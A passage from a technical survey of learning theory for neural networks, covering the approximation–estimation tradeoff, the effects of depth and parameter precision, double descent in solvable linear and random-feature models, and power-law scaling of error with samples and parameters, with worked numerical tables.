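Depth also raises the estimation error. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows roughly as NL, and a finer measure gives the same answer. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every network in the family is within a distance ε of one of them, and the estimation error is at most about its logarithm divided by n. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, showed that for fully connected networks with weights of size at most b this logarithm is

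$$W^2L \cdot \log\frac{(W+1)^L\, b^L}{\epsilon}$$

up to a constant factor in both directions, once W and L are at least 60. The exponent L inside the logarithm supplies the second factor of L. The lower limit was new, and it means that a cleverer count cannot remove the cost of depth. It doesn't rule out a smaller actual error, since the covering number only enters an upper bound.

With both effects included, and logarithms left out, the balance becomes

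$$\text{excess error} \approx (NL)^{-2s/d} + \frac{NL}{n}$$

This is the earlier formula with NL in place of N. The best value of NL is n^(d/(2s+d)), and the error at that value is the same as before. Depth therefore saves parameters but not samples. In the example with two derivatives, four inputs and a million samples, NL should be 1,000. With a budget of 250 parameters, the formula gives:

| Depth | NL | Approximation | Estimation | Excess error |
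|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.00425 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.004 | 0.00425 |

For a fixed number of parameters, deeper networks work better when samples are plentiful and shallower ones when samples are scarce. The numbers are only illustrative, because the known constructions have large constants. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Jonathan Siegel that uses a fixed width of 25d + 31 for d inputs, or 131 units for four inputs. At that width, each extra layer adds about 17,000 parameters.

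It is also doubtful whether training can find the weights that give deep networks their advantage. Many of the constructions pack information into the digits of individual weights, like the lookup table in Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) explain in *Neural Network Approximation* that deep ReLU networks can come close to so many targets that two similar targets may need very different weights. This improves approximation per parameter but reduces numerical stability, so a small change in the data can greatly change the choice of weights. If the weights must vary continuously with the target, the best possible rate for the squared error is the classical N^(−2s/d). The faster rates therefore show that accurate networks exist, but give little information about whether gradient descent finds them.

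Depth matters more when the target is analytic, meaning it has derivatives of every order and equals its own Taylor series around each point. Lai and colleagues showed that the approximation error is then at most about W^(−C·L^τ), where C is a constant and τ reaches 1 when the width grows roughly as L^d, so depth is now in the exponent. With C = τ = 1, the bound is 10^(−5) for a network of width 10 and depth 5. Doubling the width lowers it to 3 × 10^(−7), while doubling the depth instead lowers it to 10^(−10). They also proved that no ReLU network can get below a constant times W^(−2L) for every analytic target, so depth can't reduce the error much faster than this.

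For finite smoothness, the product of width and depth must grow as a power of n, n^(d/(2d+4s)), to reach the minimax rate. For analytic targets it can grow more slowly than any power, and Lai and colleagues give several combinations that work:

| Width | Depth | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|
| constant | $(\log n)^{d+3}$ | $(\log n)^{2d+9}\log\log n\,/\,n$ |
| $(\log n)^p$, with p from 1 to d + 1 | $(\log n/\log\log n)^{d+3-p}$ | $(\log n)^{2d+9}(\log\log n)^{2p-2d-5}/\,n$ |
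| $e^{C(\log n)^p}$, with p between 0 and 1 | $(\log n)^{2-p}(\log\log n)^2$ | $e^{C(\log n)^p}(\log n)^{7-p}(\log\log n)^4/\,n$ |

The minimax rate is (log n)^d/n, so all these bounds are optimal apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Those factors are enormous at realistic sample sizes. With four inputs, the constant-width bound contains (log n)^17, and if its constants are 1, the bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 3 × 10^32. The table therefore can't guide the choice of width and depth for an actual dataset, but it does show that the network hardly needs to grow with the data when the target is smooth enough.

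### Larger or more precise parameters in place of more of them

A parameter count also leaves out how much information each parameter holds. Li and colleagues studied networks of width W and fixed depth in which every parameter has B bits. For targets of smoothness β ≤ 1, they proved that the approximation error of the best such network is proportional to (W²B)^(−β/d). At fixed depth, W²B is proportional to the total number of bits in the network, so width and precision are interchangeable.

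Combining this with an estimation term of W²B/n gives a range of optimal networks instead of one best N. The excess error reaches the minimax rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), without a logarithmic factor, whenever W²B is proportional to n^(d/(2β+d)). For β = 1, four inputs and a million samples, W²B should be about 10,000 if the constants are 1. A width of 71 with two-bit parameters (−1, 0 or 1), a width of 18 with 32-bit parameters and a width of 11 with 83-bit parameters all satisfy this. The amount of data therefore determines how many bits the network should hold, and the developer can divide them among many coarse parameters or a few precise ones.

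Larger weights can also replace width, but they must be exponentially larger, because the error depends on W²·log(eWT), where T is the largest allowed weight. Li and colleagues describe a network with six hidden layers and at most 8d + 27 nonzero parameters (59 for four inputs) that can approximate any target in the class as closely as desired. For an error of 0.1, however, the logarithm of the largest weight would have to be around 10,000.

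These results depend on a specially designed activation function that repeats like a triangular wave for positive inputs and follows an exponential curve for negative ones. Increasing a unit's input weight makes the wave oscillate more often without adding units. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units can't do this. A fixed-depth network built from them has a minimum error on this class of targets that only more width can lower, however large or precise its weights are. So for the networks that developers commonly use, N remains a reasonable measure of capacity once each parameter has enough digits.

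### What the guarantees leave open

To use the formula for N\*, a developer has to know how smooth the target is. Suppose the target has two derivatives and four inputs, as in the main example, but the developer assumes one derivative. The formula then gives 10,000 parameters instead of 1,000, and the excess error is 0.0101 instead of 0.002. Assuming four derivatives gives 100 parameters and, by coincidence, the same error of 0.0101. Barron avoided this problem by fitting networks of many sizes, adding a complexity penalty to each training error, and choosing the size with the lowest total. He proved that this reaches the same order of error as the best size chosen in advance, even when C_f is unknown. A minimax rate describes the hardest target in its class, so a particular target may be much easier to learn.

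Most of these theorems also assume that training reaches, or comes very close to, the lowest training error the network can achieve. Schmidt-Hieber measured the gap between the trained network's training error and this minimum. If the gap is larger than the guaranteed rate, the excess error is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the gap. Extra samples therefore help little when training stops well short of the minimum, unless training improves as well. In 1993 Barron noted that nobody had an algorithm with a proven polynomial running time for his class of targets, even though networks can approximate those targets without the curse of dimensionality.

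The constants are mostly unknown, and the examples above set them to 1 only to show the arithmetic. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to make his constants small. He suggested that large constants might explain why deep learning outperforms other methods only on large datasets. In his explanation, the network gains a fast rate by adapting to the structure of the target, but large constants outweigh that advantage when n is small.

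Finally, the rise in error beyond N\* comes from a term that is only an upper limit for networks, and restraining the weights can remove the rise. Yang and Zhou analysed ReLU networks of any width, with a cap on the combined size of their weights. The cap grows with n and replaces N in the balance, and the excess error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. For two derivatives and four inputs, the exponent is 0.36, against the optimal 0.5; for 100 inputs, it is 0.037 against 0.038. So with many inputs, a network with far more parameters than samples has almost the same guarantee as one of the best size, if the developer chooses the cap correctly.

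## Solvable models I: why the error peaks when samples and parameters are equal

When the output is linear in the parameters and the inputs are random, researchers can calculate the expected error exactly, with no unknown constants. Unlike the additive formula and the balance of approximation and estimation error, the result has a sharp peak where n equals N. When there are slightly fewer samples than parameters, adding samples makes the predictions worse.

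### An exact formula for linear regression

Suppose each sample has N input features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true output is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². β is the list of true weights, and |β|² is the sum of their squares, which is also the variance of the noise-free output. The network is a single linear unit with N weights and no bias, trained on squared error.

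With more samples than weights, one setting of the weights has the lowest training error. With fewer samples than weights, infinitely many settings fit every sample exactly, noise included. Gradient descent from zero weights then ends at the setting with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm fit. The interpolation threshold is therefore at n = N. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved a formula that holds for every finite n and N. When all features are included, it gives

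$$\text{excess error}=\begin{cases}\left(1-\dfrac{n}{N}\right)|\beta|^2+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{N-n-1} & \text{if } n\le N-2\\[2mm] \infty & \text{if } N-1\le n\le N+1\\[1mm] \sigma^2\,\dfrac{N}{n-N-1} & \text{if } n\ge N+2\end{cases}$$

The term with |β|² comes from missing signal. The samples carry information about the weights in only n of the N directions, and the minimum-norm fit sets the weights to zero in the others. The terms with σ² come from fitting noise. When n is much larger than N, the last line is close to σ²N/n, the estimation error used in the previous section.

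The table gives the error for N = 100, σ² = 0.25 and |β|² = 1. Its last column is for a regularized fit, discussed below.

| Samples, n | Missing signal | Fitted noise | Excess error | Excess error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 24.50 | 24.52 | 0.40 |
| 102 | 0 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 0.38 |
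| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Without regularization, the error falls until n is about 49, then rises, and does not drop below its level at 49 until n reaches 135. Between 74 and 126 samples, the fit is worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess error of 1.

The peak also changes the 1 percent comparison between samples and parameters. At n = 90, one more sample raises the error from 2.60 to 2.93, while one more parameter lowers it to 2.36 if the same signal is spread over 101 features. At n = 110, one more sample lowers the error from 2.78 to 2.50, and one more parameter raises it to 3.16. Near the threshold, any change that widens the gap between n and N lowers the error.

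Nakkiran (2019) checked the rise and fall by simulation in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, using 1,000 features and a noise variance σ² of 0.01. The average test error over 50 trials closely matched the large-N formula. The size of the peak depends on the noise. If σ² is zero, the error falls in a straight line to zero at n = N. If σ² is larger than |β|², the error rises from the first sample until the threshold.

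### Why noise has so much effect near n = N

The error peaks because the fit amplifies noise in directions where the training inputs vary little. A singular value decomposition of the training inputs, arranged as a table with n rows and N columns, finds perpendicular directions in the space of weights. It gives each direction a singular value γ, which measures how strongly the inputs vary along it. The fit estimates the weight in that direction by dividing the corresponding variation in the outputs by γ. This also divides the noise by γ, so noise in each direction adds σ²/γ² to the expected squared error. With σ² = 0.25, a direction with γ² = 100 adds 0.0025, and one with γ² = 0.25 adds 1.

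For large n and N, the nonzero values of γ² lie between (√N − √n)² and (√N + √n)². With N = 100 features, the lower end is 8.6 at n = 50, 0.26 at n = 90, zero at n = 100 and 17 at n = 200. So the fit uses very weakly measured directions only when n is close to N. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) reaches the same explanation by analysing gradient descent, whose excess error depends on the smallest nonzero γ².

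Nakkiran explains the effect of adding one sample to n existing ones. The new sample's feature vector has a squared length of about N, but on average only N − n of that lies in directions the earlier samples don't cover. With N = 100, this is about 50 when n is 50 and about 1 when n is 99. To fit the new output without spoiling the fit to the earlier ones, the weights can move only along the uncovered part of the vector, and the shorter that part is, the further they must move. Because the new output contains noise, a short uncovered part leads to large, mostly wrong changes in the weights. Beyond n = N, no uncovered directions are left, so each further sample adds information about the weakly measured ones and averages out some noise.

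### When more features lower the error

The same peak appears when the number of samples is fixed and the number of features grows. Beyond the peak, the error depends on the signal the extra features bring. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues worked this out for several cases in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), using the signal-to-noise ratio S = |β|²/σ².

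If the features always contain the whole signal and a larger N only spreads it more thinly, extra features have no real benefit. When S is above 1, the error past the peak is lowest at N/n = √S/(√S − 1). With S = 4, as in the example, this minimum is at N = 2n, where the excess error is 0.75. As N grows further, it climbs back towards 1, the error of always predicting zero. When S is 1 or less, the error falls past the peak but never below 1. In both cases, a small N gives a lower error.

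Belkin and colleagues considered features that each carry a little of the signal. Suppose the output depends on D features, and the network uses N of them chosen at random. The signal in the unused features then acts as additional noise, since the network cannot account for it. Their example has D = 100, n = 40, |β|² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, for which the formula gives:

| Features used, N | 0 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
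|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error | 1.00 | 1.68 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Using all 100 features is best, even though there are only 40 samples. This happens whenever S is larger than D/(D − n − 1). Here S is 25 and the threshold is 1.7. The result depends on choosing features at random. If the developer knows which features matter most and adds them in that order, the best N is at most n. Having more parameters than samples therefore helps when there are many weak features and no good way to choose among them.

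Hastie and colleagues found a similar result when later features add less signal than earlier ones. If S is above 1 and the missing share of the signal falls slowly enough, the error is lowest at some N above n, although it rises again when N becomes very large. In another of their models, the output depends on a few hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. The error in this model keeps falling past the threshold however many features are added, because each extra feature helps average out the measurement noise.

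Random-feature networks are closer to ordinary neural networks than linear regression is. They have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The number of trained parameters N is therefore the number of hidden units, which the developer can change without changing the inputs. For a special class of activation functions, Hastie and colleagues proved that the error has the same limit as in linear regression with independent features, averaged over random true weights. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) extended this to a full description of the error of nonlinear random-feature models, with and without regularization. According to Nakkiran, their analysis also shows that bias can increase with more samples when the target is nonlinear and the model cannot represent it.

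The error can peak even when the labels have no noise. Belkin and colleagues proved this for a model whose features are waves of different frequencies. The peak occurs because the waves left out of the model act as noise. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) gives the corresponding formulas for noisy data.

### Training time and starting weights

The minimum-norm fit is the end point of training, but developers often stop earlier. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated the error at every moment of gradient descent. The weight in each direction approaches its final value at a rate proportional to γ². By the time the weight in a direction with γ² = 100 has moved 99 percent of the way to its final value, the weight in one with γ² = 0.25 has moved about 1 percent. Training therefore fits the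 weakly measured directions, which cause the peak, last.

Stopping early leaves these directions almost unlearned but loses little signal. In the example, each of the 100 directions holds 0.01 of the signal on average. Fully learning the direction with γ² = 0.25 raises its expected error from 0.01 to 1. In Advani and colleagues' calculations with S = 5, stopping at the best time came within 3 percent of the lowest error any method can reach in this model.

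This depends on small starting weights. When n is below N, the data give no information about N − n of the directions, and gradient descent never changes the weights there. If the starting weights are random and the sum of their squares is 1, the missing-signal term doubles. At n = 50, the fully trained network then has an excess error of 1.26 instead of 0.76. Above n = N, the starting weights have no effect on the final result. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) describes this change as a phase transition, mathematically similar to the onset of superconductivity. The paper reports that exactly at the threshold, the error keeps growing with training time and never levels off.

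Advani and colleagues then trained random-feature networks with 1 to 16,326 hidden units on 300 noisy samples from a network with 30 hidden units, at a signal-to-noise ratio (S) of 1. With early stopping, the largest network had the lowest error. After very long training, the best network had about 60 hidden units, and the difference in error between early stopping and long training was greatest near 300 hidden units. With much less noise (S = 10), the largest networks did best even without early stopping. So the best N depended on the noise and the length of training as well as on n. When they trained both layers, the peak moved to the size at which the total number of weights equalled n, and the error there levelled off instead of growing without limit.

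### How the right penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression, a form of weight decay, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the total squared error on the training set. This multiplies the unregularized estimate in each direction by γ²/(γ² + λ). Estimates in strongly measured directions hardly change, while those in weakly measured directions shrink almost to zero.

In the model with independent features, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the best penalty is λ = Nσ²/|β|², whatever the number of samples. In the example this is 25. It is also the value of γ² at which the noise from learning a direction, σ²/γ², equals the average signal in it, |β|²/N. The expected excess error then becomes

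$$\text{excess error}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_i^2+\lambda}\right]$$

where γᵢ is zero for directions that the data do not cover. In the example no direction can now contribute more than 0.01. The formula also leads directly to their main result. An extra sample can increase the singular values, taken in order of size, but can never decrease them. Every term of the sum therefore falls or stays the same, so more data never raises the expected error. As the earlier table shows, the error at n = 90 drops from 2.60 to about 0.43, and there is no peak at 100.

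The theorem holds for all n, N and β, including when the penalty is larger than the best one. But it requires independent normal features of equal variance, a linear target and normal noise of constant variance. Nakkiran and colleagues found a counterexample with a different feature distribution and noise whose variance depends on the input, where more data can raise the error even with the best penalty. For correlated normal features, they conjecture that the result holds and support this with numerical checks. They proved it in that case only for a modified penalty that uses the correlations between features, which a developer might estimate from unlabelled data.

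They proved a similar result for parameters. If the network receives N random combinations of a larger set of independent features and uses the best penalty, increasing N never raises the expected error. This result doesn't cover features of unequal value. In an example by Hastie and colleagues, where later features add less and less signal but are as variable as the early ones, the best-tuned error is lowest when N is close to n, because the penalty applies equally to useful and useless features. In their model with hidden variables, by contrast, the lowest error requires many more features than samples and almost no penalty, because the noise in the features already acts as regularization. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) also examines when infinitely many parameters are optimal.

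A developer does not know σ² or |β|² and so cannot calculate the best penalty. Hastie and colleagues showed that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training sample from a fit to all the others, works as well as using the best penalty when n and N are large.

### One fit or an average of many

A recent explanation starts from data compression. If a model gives an outcome the probability q, an efficient code needs a length of log(1/q) to record that outcome. The average length for new data is the cross-entropy, and the excess error is the extra length caused by not knowing the true source. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, proved that the excess error of the best-fitting network is at most the sum of four terms:

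- the difference between its excess error on the true source and on the closest source that the network can represent;
- the worst-case cost that any predictor must pay for not knowing the parameters in advance;
- the extra cost of the chosen prior, which is a probability distribution over weight settings before training;
- the largest possible cost of using one fitted network instead of averaging the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its probability given the data.

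The second term cannot fall as the network grows, so it cannot explain why the error comes down again after the peak. Cheng and Spiegel attribute much of the peak to the fourth term. In linear regression, if the true weights come from a normal distribution, the weighted average of all predictions is the ridge fit with the best penalty, so a single fit can be compared with it exactly. At n = 90 in the example, the error is 2.60 for a single unregularized fit and 0.43 for the ridge fit, a difference of about 2.2.

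For deep networks they could only approximate the average. They trained convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with random labels, for which the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth and has a cross-entropy of 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks had a mean cross-entropy of 8.659, while an average over networks sampled with a noisy form of gradient descent scored 2.303. This is strong evidence that, when the labels are pure noise, the peak comes from relying on a single fit. The evidence is weaker for ordinary data, because the bound is only an upper limit and they did not measure its terms separately.

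### What the linear model leaves out

In linear regression N is also the number of inputs, so changing the size of the network changes the task. Random-feature networks avoid this, but their features are still fixed before training, and Hastie and colleagues warn that learning them could significantly change the behaviour. Among deep networks, these models most closely resemble very wide ones whose weights barely change during training. The output of such a network is approximately linear in the changes to its weights, and each parameter acts as one feature.

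The formulas also apply only to squared error, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) notes that some other losses may produce no peak at all. Trained deep networks can show similar peaks, but their threshold depends on the training procedure as well as on N.

The features in the main example all have the same variance, and on average each carries the same share of the signal. Every direction is therefore equally hard to learn, so without noise the error falls linearly as n grows. Real data usually have a few strong directions and many weak ones, so the error falls along a curve whose shape depends on how quickly the strengths decline.

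## Solvable models II: data with many features of decreasing importance

In language, a few words and rules matter in almost every sentence, and a great many matter only now and then. The solvable models in this section copy that pattern. The correct output is a sum of contributions from many features, ranked by strength, and the strength of feature number i falls as a power law, i^(−γ). Leaving a feature out costs its squared strength. A network that has learned only the k strongest features therefore has an excess error of

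$$\sum_{i>k} i^{-2\gamma}\;\approx\;\frac{k^{1-2\gamma}}{2\gamma-1}$$

for any γ above ½. With γ = 1.25 this error falls as k^(−1.5), so learning twice as many features divides it by 2.8.

Both n and N limit k. The number of parameters limits how many features the network can store, and the number of samples limits how many it can detect during training. The smaller of these two limits determines the error, so raising the other reduces the error little and sometimes increases it. The models differ in how many samples and parameters each feature requires, and these requirements determine the exponents.

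### Which exponents depend on the data

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguished four regimes, according to which of n and N is much larger and which one the developer increases:

| Change | N far below n | N far above n |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | Error approaches a floor set by N, and the remaining difference shrinks as 1/n | Error falls as n^(−α), where α depends on the data |
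| More parameters | Error falls as N^(−α), where α depends on the data | Error approaches a floor set by n, and the remaining difference shrinks as 1/width |

The 1/n and 1/width rates don't depend on the dataset or the architecture. If N stays fixed and n grows, the trained network approaches a single limit. With finite n, the training loss fluctuates around its expected value with a variance proportional to 1/n, and if the outcome of training depends smoothly on the loss, the test error differs from its limit by a similar amount. Networks also approach a limit as they get wider, with a variance around it proportional to 1/width. In a deep network N grows as the square of the width, so this variance falls only as 1/√N, compared with 1/N in linear models.

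The other two rates depend on how finely the network can resolve the inputs. Suppose the inputs lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions, even if each input consists of many more numbers. The distance from a new input to the nearest of n training examples shrinks as n^(−1/m). If the network fits the examples and is a good piecewise linear approximation between them, its error grows as the fourth power of that distance, so it falls as n^(−4/m). The smoothness balance gives N the same exponent when the target has two derivatives. Halving the error takes four times as many samples for m = 8 and 16 times as many for m = 16.

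Bahri and colleagues proved only a weaker upper bound of n^(−1/m), for smooth networks and targets. The exponent 4/m rests on an argument about typical cases. It held when they trained networks to imitate a random network. The relation was less clear for convolutional networks on standard image datasets. Merging image classes into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, but adding noise to the images or switching datasets changed them a lot.

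In linear models with fixed features and no noise, they argued, the two data-dependent exponents are equal. If the variance of the i-th feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), the error falls as n^(−α) when samples are scarce and as N^(−α) when parameters are scarce. Each parameter stores one feature and each sample determines one, so neither helps much without the other. With noise, the error behaves differently once samples are plentiful. For a similar linear model, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) gives an error that falls as n^(−α) below the interpolation threshold, followed by the peak and then the N/n rate of ordinary linear regression.

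### A network whose width limits the number of features

*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) studies a small network that, unlike a linear model, can learn its features. The network has d inputs and one hidden layer of p units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, squares it and subtracts the average value of the square. The network adds up the units with fixed output weights, so it has N = p × d trainable parameters.

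Because each unit squares its weighted sum of the inputs, the output depends on the weights only through a d × d matrix with one coefficient for each product of two inputs. Each unit contributes one direction to this matrix, so its rank is at most p. Each direction is a feature, so a network of width p can store at most p features. The target is a matrix of the same kind with d directions, the i-th with strength i^(−γ), and the training outputs contain noise of variance σ².

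According to the theory, the trained table looks like the true table plus a table of random noise, with all but the p strongest directions removed. The noise directions have strengths up to about σ√(d/n). A true feature stands out only if its strength is more than about half of that, so the number of learnable features is, up to a constant, (n/(σ²d))^(1/(2γ)). The effect of width then depends on how it compares with this count:

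- With fewer units than learnable features, every unit captures a true feature. The excess error is the cost of the missing ones, p^(1−2γ)/(2γ−1).
- With more units than learnable features, but with N still below n, the extra units capture the strongest noise directions. Each costs its squared strength, σ²d/n, and the error is about σ²pd/n. Since pd is N, this is the σ²N/n of linear regression.

Girardin and colleagues derived these as separate cases. Adding them gives one formula for the whole range below the interpolation threshold, correct up to a constant factor:

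$$\text{excess error}\;\approx\;\frac{p^{1-2\gamma}}{2\gamma-1}+\frac{\sigma^2\,p\,d}{n}$$

The slope with respect to p is −p^(−2γ) + σ²d/n. Setting it to zero gives the best width, and substituting that width gives the error:

$$p^*=\left(\frac{n}{\sigma^2 d}\right)^{\frac{1}{2\gamma}},\qquad \text{excess error}\approx\frac{2\gamma}{2\gamma-1}\left(\frac{n}{\sigma^2 d}\right)^{-1+\frac{1}{2\gamma}}$$

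For γ = 1.25 the best width grows as (n/d)^0.4 and the error falls as (n/d)^(−0.6). The table gives the formula's values for 1,000 inputs and σ² = 1. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.34.

| Width p | N | Missing features | Excess error, n = 32,000 | Excess error, n = 1,024,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.236 | 0.298 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.083 | **0.208** | 0.087 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0.037 |
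| 16 | 16,000 | 0.010 | 0.510 | **0.026** |
| 32 | 32,000 | 0.004 | interpolation threshold | 0.035 |

Increasing the number of samples 32-fold, from 32,000 to 1,024,000, raises the best width from 4 to 16, which takes four times as many parameters, and lowers the error by a factor of eight. Adding 1 percent more parameters helps more than adding 1 percent more samples only below a width of 3 for the smaller dataset and 12 for the larger. Beyond the best width, extra parameters raise the error. The formula applies when n is between about d and d^(1+2γ), which here means from 1,000 to about 30 billion samples.

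### Where more width helps, does nothing or harms

Past the interpolation threshold the error changes direction again. For the same network with 32,000 samples and very weak weight decay, the theory gives four ranges of width:

| Width | Effect of more width | Excess error, up to a constant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 4 | Helps | p^(−1.5) | Each new unit stores a true feature |
| About 4 to 32 | Harms | pd/n | Each new unit stores noise |
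| About 32 to 120 | Helps | n/(pd) | The network fits every sample, and the noise directions become weaker as their number grows |
| Above about 120 | Does nothing | constant | The fit with the smallest weights uses only about 120 directions |

With Girardin and colleagues' constants, the error on the final plateau is about 0.31, compared with 0.21 at the best small width. So the error of very wide networks falls from its peak but stays above that of the best small network. In this theory, the gap depends on the noise and the amount of data. When n is only a little above d, the error on the plateau falls with n at the same rate as the error at the best small width, and which is lower depends on the constants. In simulations with 400 inputs and γ = 0.6, the best width jumped from a narrow network to the start of the plateau as the noise decreased.

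More data also removes some of these ranges of width. Once n is above about d², even the widest network cannot fit every sample, so there is no threshold past which the error falls again. Once n is above d^(1+2γ), all d features are learnable, and the range where extra width hurts disappears too. Extra width then helps until p reaches d, where the error drops abruptly because the network includes every feature.

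On the plateau, adding samples can increase the error. When d is large, the plateau error first falls as n grows, rises as n approaches d², and then falls again. This is the same double descent in n as in linear regression.

### Weight decay or pruning in place of a narrow network

A narrow network does well in this model because it has too little capacity to fit the noise. Weight decay can also keep the noise out. It reduces the strength of every direction in the trained table by the same amount and sets the weakest to zero, so a penalty just large enough to remove the noise directions keeps most of the true ones. The best penalty is proportional to √(n/N). With it, the harmful range disappears, and the error falls until the width reaches about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) and then stays constant as the width grows. A stronger penalty also removes true features, and a very strong one sets all weights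 to zero.

A developer can also train a full-width network and then prune it, keeping only the strongest directions. Girardin and colleagues found that the best width, the best penalty and the best amount of pruning all give an error that falls at the same rate, the fastest that any method could reach on this problem. The equivalence covers only the exponents, not the constants. Pruning needs only one training run, while tuning the width or the penalty takes several. A penalty can compensate for a network that is too wide, but nothing can compensate for one that is too narrow, so a developer who does not know γ is safer with a wide network and a tuned penalty than with a guess at the best width.

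These results on narrow networks are unproven. Girardin and colleagues applied equations that physicists derived for n proportional to d² to other sample sizes. Existing proofs cover only p ≥ d, where training has no bad local minima. The equations pass a standard stability check at small widths, but where the units store noise they pass only if n is well above d². Girardin and colleagues doubt that the check means much outside the original setting. In their simulations with 400 inputs, the errors of trained networks matched the theory closely, even for a network with a single hidden unit.

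### The least error any method could reach

The same count of learnable features appears in a model with a different network, used to study a different question. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) asked how well any method could recover a network from its noisy outputs. The target network has d inputs and k hidden units, with k proportional to d, and the output weight of the i-th hidden unit falls as i^(−γ). They compared the target with an ideal learner that knows everything about it except its hidden weights. This learner averages the predictions from all possible settings of those weights, weighting each setting by its probability given the data. No other method has a lower expected squared error.

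A hidden unit is learnable if

$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{(\text{strength})^2}{\sigma^2+\text{excess error}}$$

exceeds a threshold that depends only on the activation function. The excess error appears next to the noise because the units that the learner has not yet recovered act as noise for the others. As n grows, the units cross the threshold one after another, from strongest to weakest, and the learner's knowledge of each jumps from nothing to a good estimate.

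Each learned unit then adds about d/n to the error, because it has d weights to estimate, and each unlearned one adds its squared strength. This makes a unit worth learning roughly when its squared strength exceeds d/n, which again gives about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) learnable units. The total error is about the number of learnable units times d/n. There are two stages:

- While n is below about k^(2γ)·d, more samples bring more units within reach, and the error falls as n^(−1+1/(2γ)).
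- Above that point the learner knows all k units, more samples only refine them, and the error falls as kd/n, which is N/n.

The first stage can cover a wide range of sample sizes. In one example, with d = 200, k = 100 and γ = 1, the target has 20,000 hidden weights, and the second stage begins at about two million samples. At 40,000 samples, or two per weight, only about 14 of the 100 units are learnable if the constants are 1.

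Nguyen and Barbier then trained ordinary networks of different widths on data from this target with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. At two samples per weight, a narrower network had a lower test error than one with the full 100 units. As width increased, the error fell roughly as p^(1−2γ) and then rose. Networks of about the right width also came close to the ideal exponents in n, but they failed to learn the weakest 5 percent or so of the target's units, even with large datasets. The experiments cannot show whether this is a limit on efficient algorithms in general or a result of the training settings.

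Nguyen and Barbier derived their formulas with a heuristic method that analyzes each unit by treating the combined effect of the others as random noise. Simulations of the ideal learner agreed with the predicted errors, but they started with the learnable units at their true values, so they don't confirm how many units are learnable. The theory covers only certain activation functions, including tanh but not ReLU, although Nguyen and Barbier expect the exponents to be the same for others.

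Their extension to two hidden layers shows how much depth can change the error rate. If the first layer has k₁ units, the ideal learner learns nothing until n is proportional to k₁d. It then recovers the first layer and the strongest second-layer units in a single jump. From then on, the first layer sets the rate, and the error is proportional to k₁d/n however quickly the strengths of the second-layer units fall. The slow stage with the exponent −1+1/(2γ) does not occur.

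### Features too rare to appear in the training data

In the models so far, every feature is present in every example, and noise hides the weak ones. In real data, a feature may also go unlearned because it never occurs in the training set, as with the name of a rare tumour in a collection of medical notes. Sous and Winer (2026) model this case without noise in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*. Feature j is active in an example with probability j^(−(α₁+1)) and, when active, has the value ±j^(−(α₂+1)/2). The target is a weighted sum of all the features. The network receives N random mixtures of the features and trains one output weight for each mixture.

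If α₁ is above 0, n samples contain at least one occurrence of about

$$K(n)=\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_1+1}\right)n^{1/(\alpha_1+1)}$$

different features, where Γ is the gamma function. The others cannot influence training at all, and their variance remains as error. The network also cannot resolve more than about N features. Together these limits give

$$\text{excess error}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N^{\alpha_1+\alpha_2+1}}+\frac{1}{n^{(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+1)/(\alpha_1+1)}}$$

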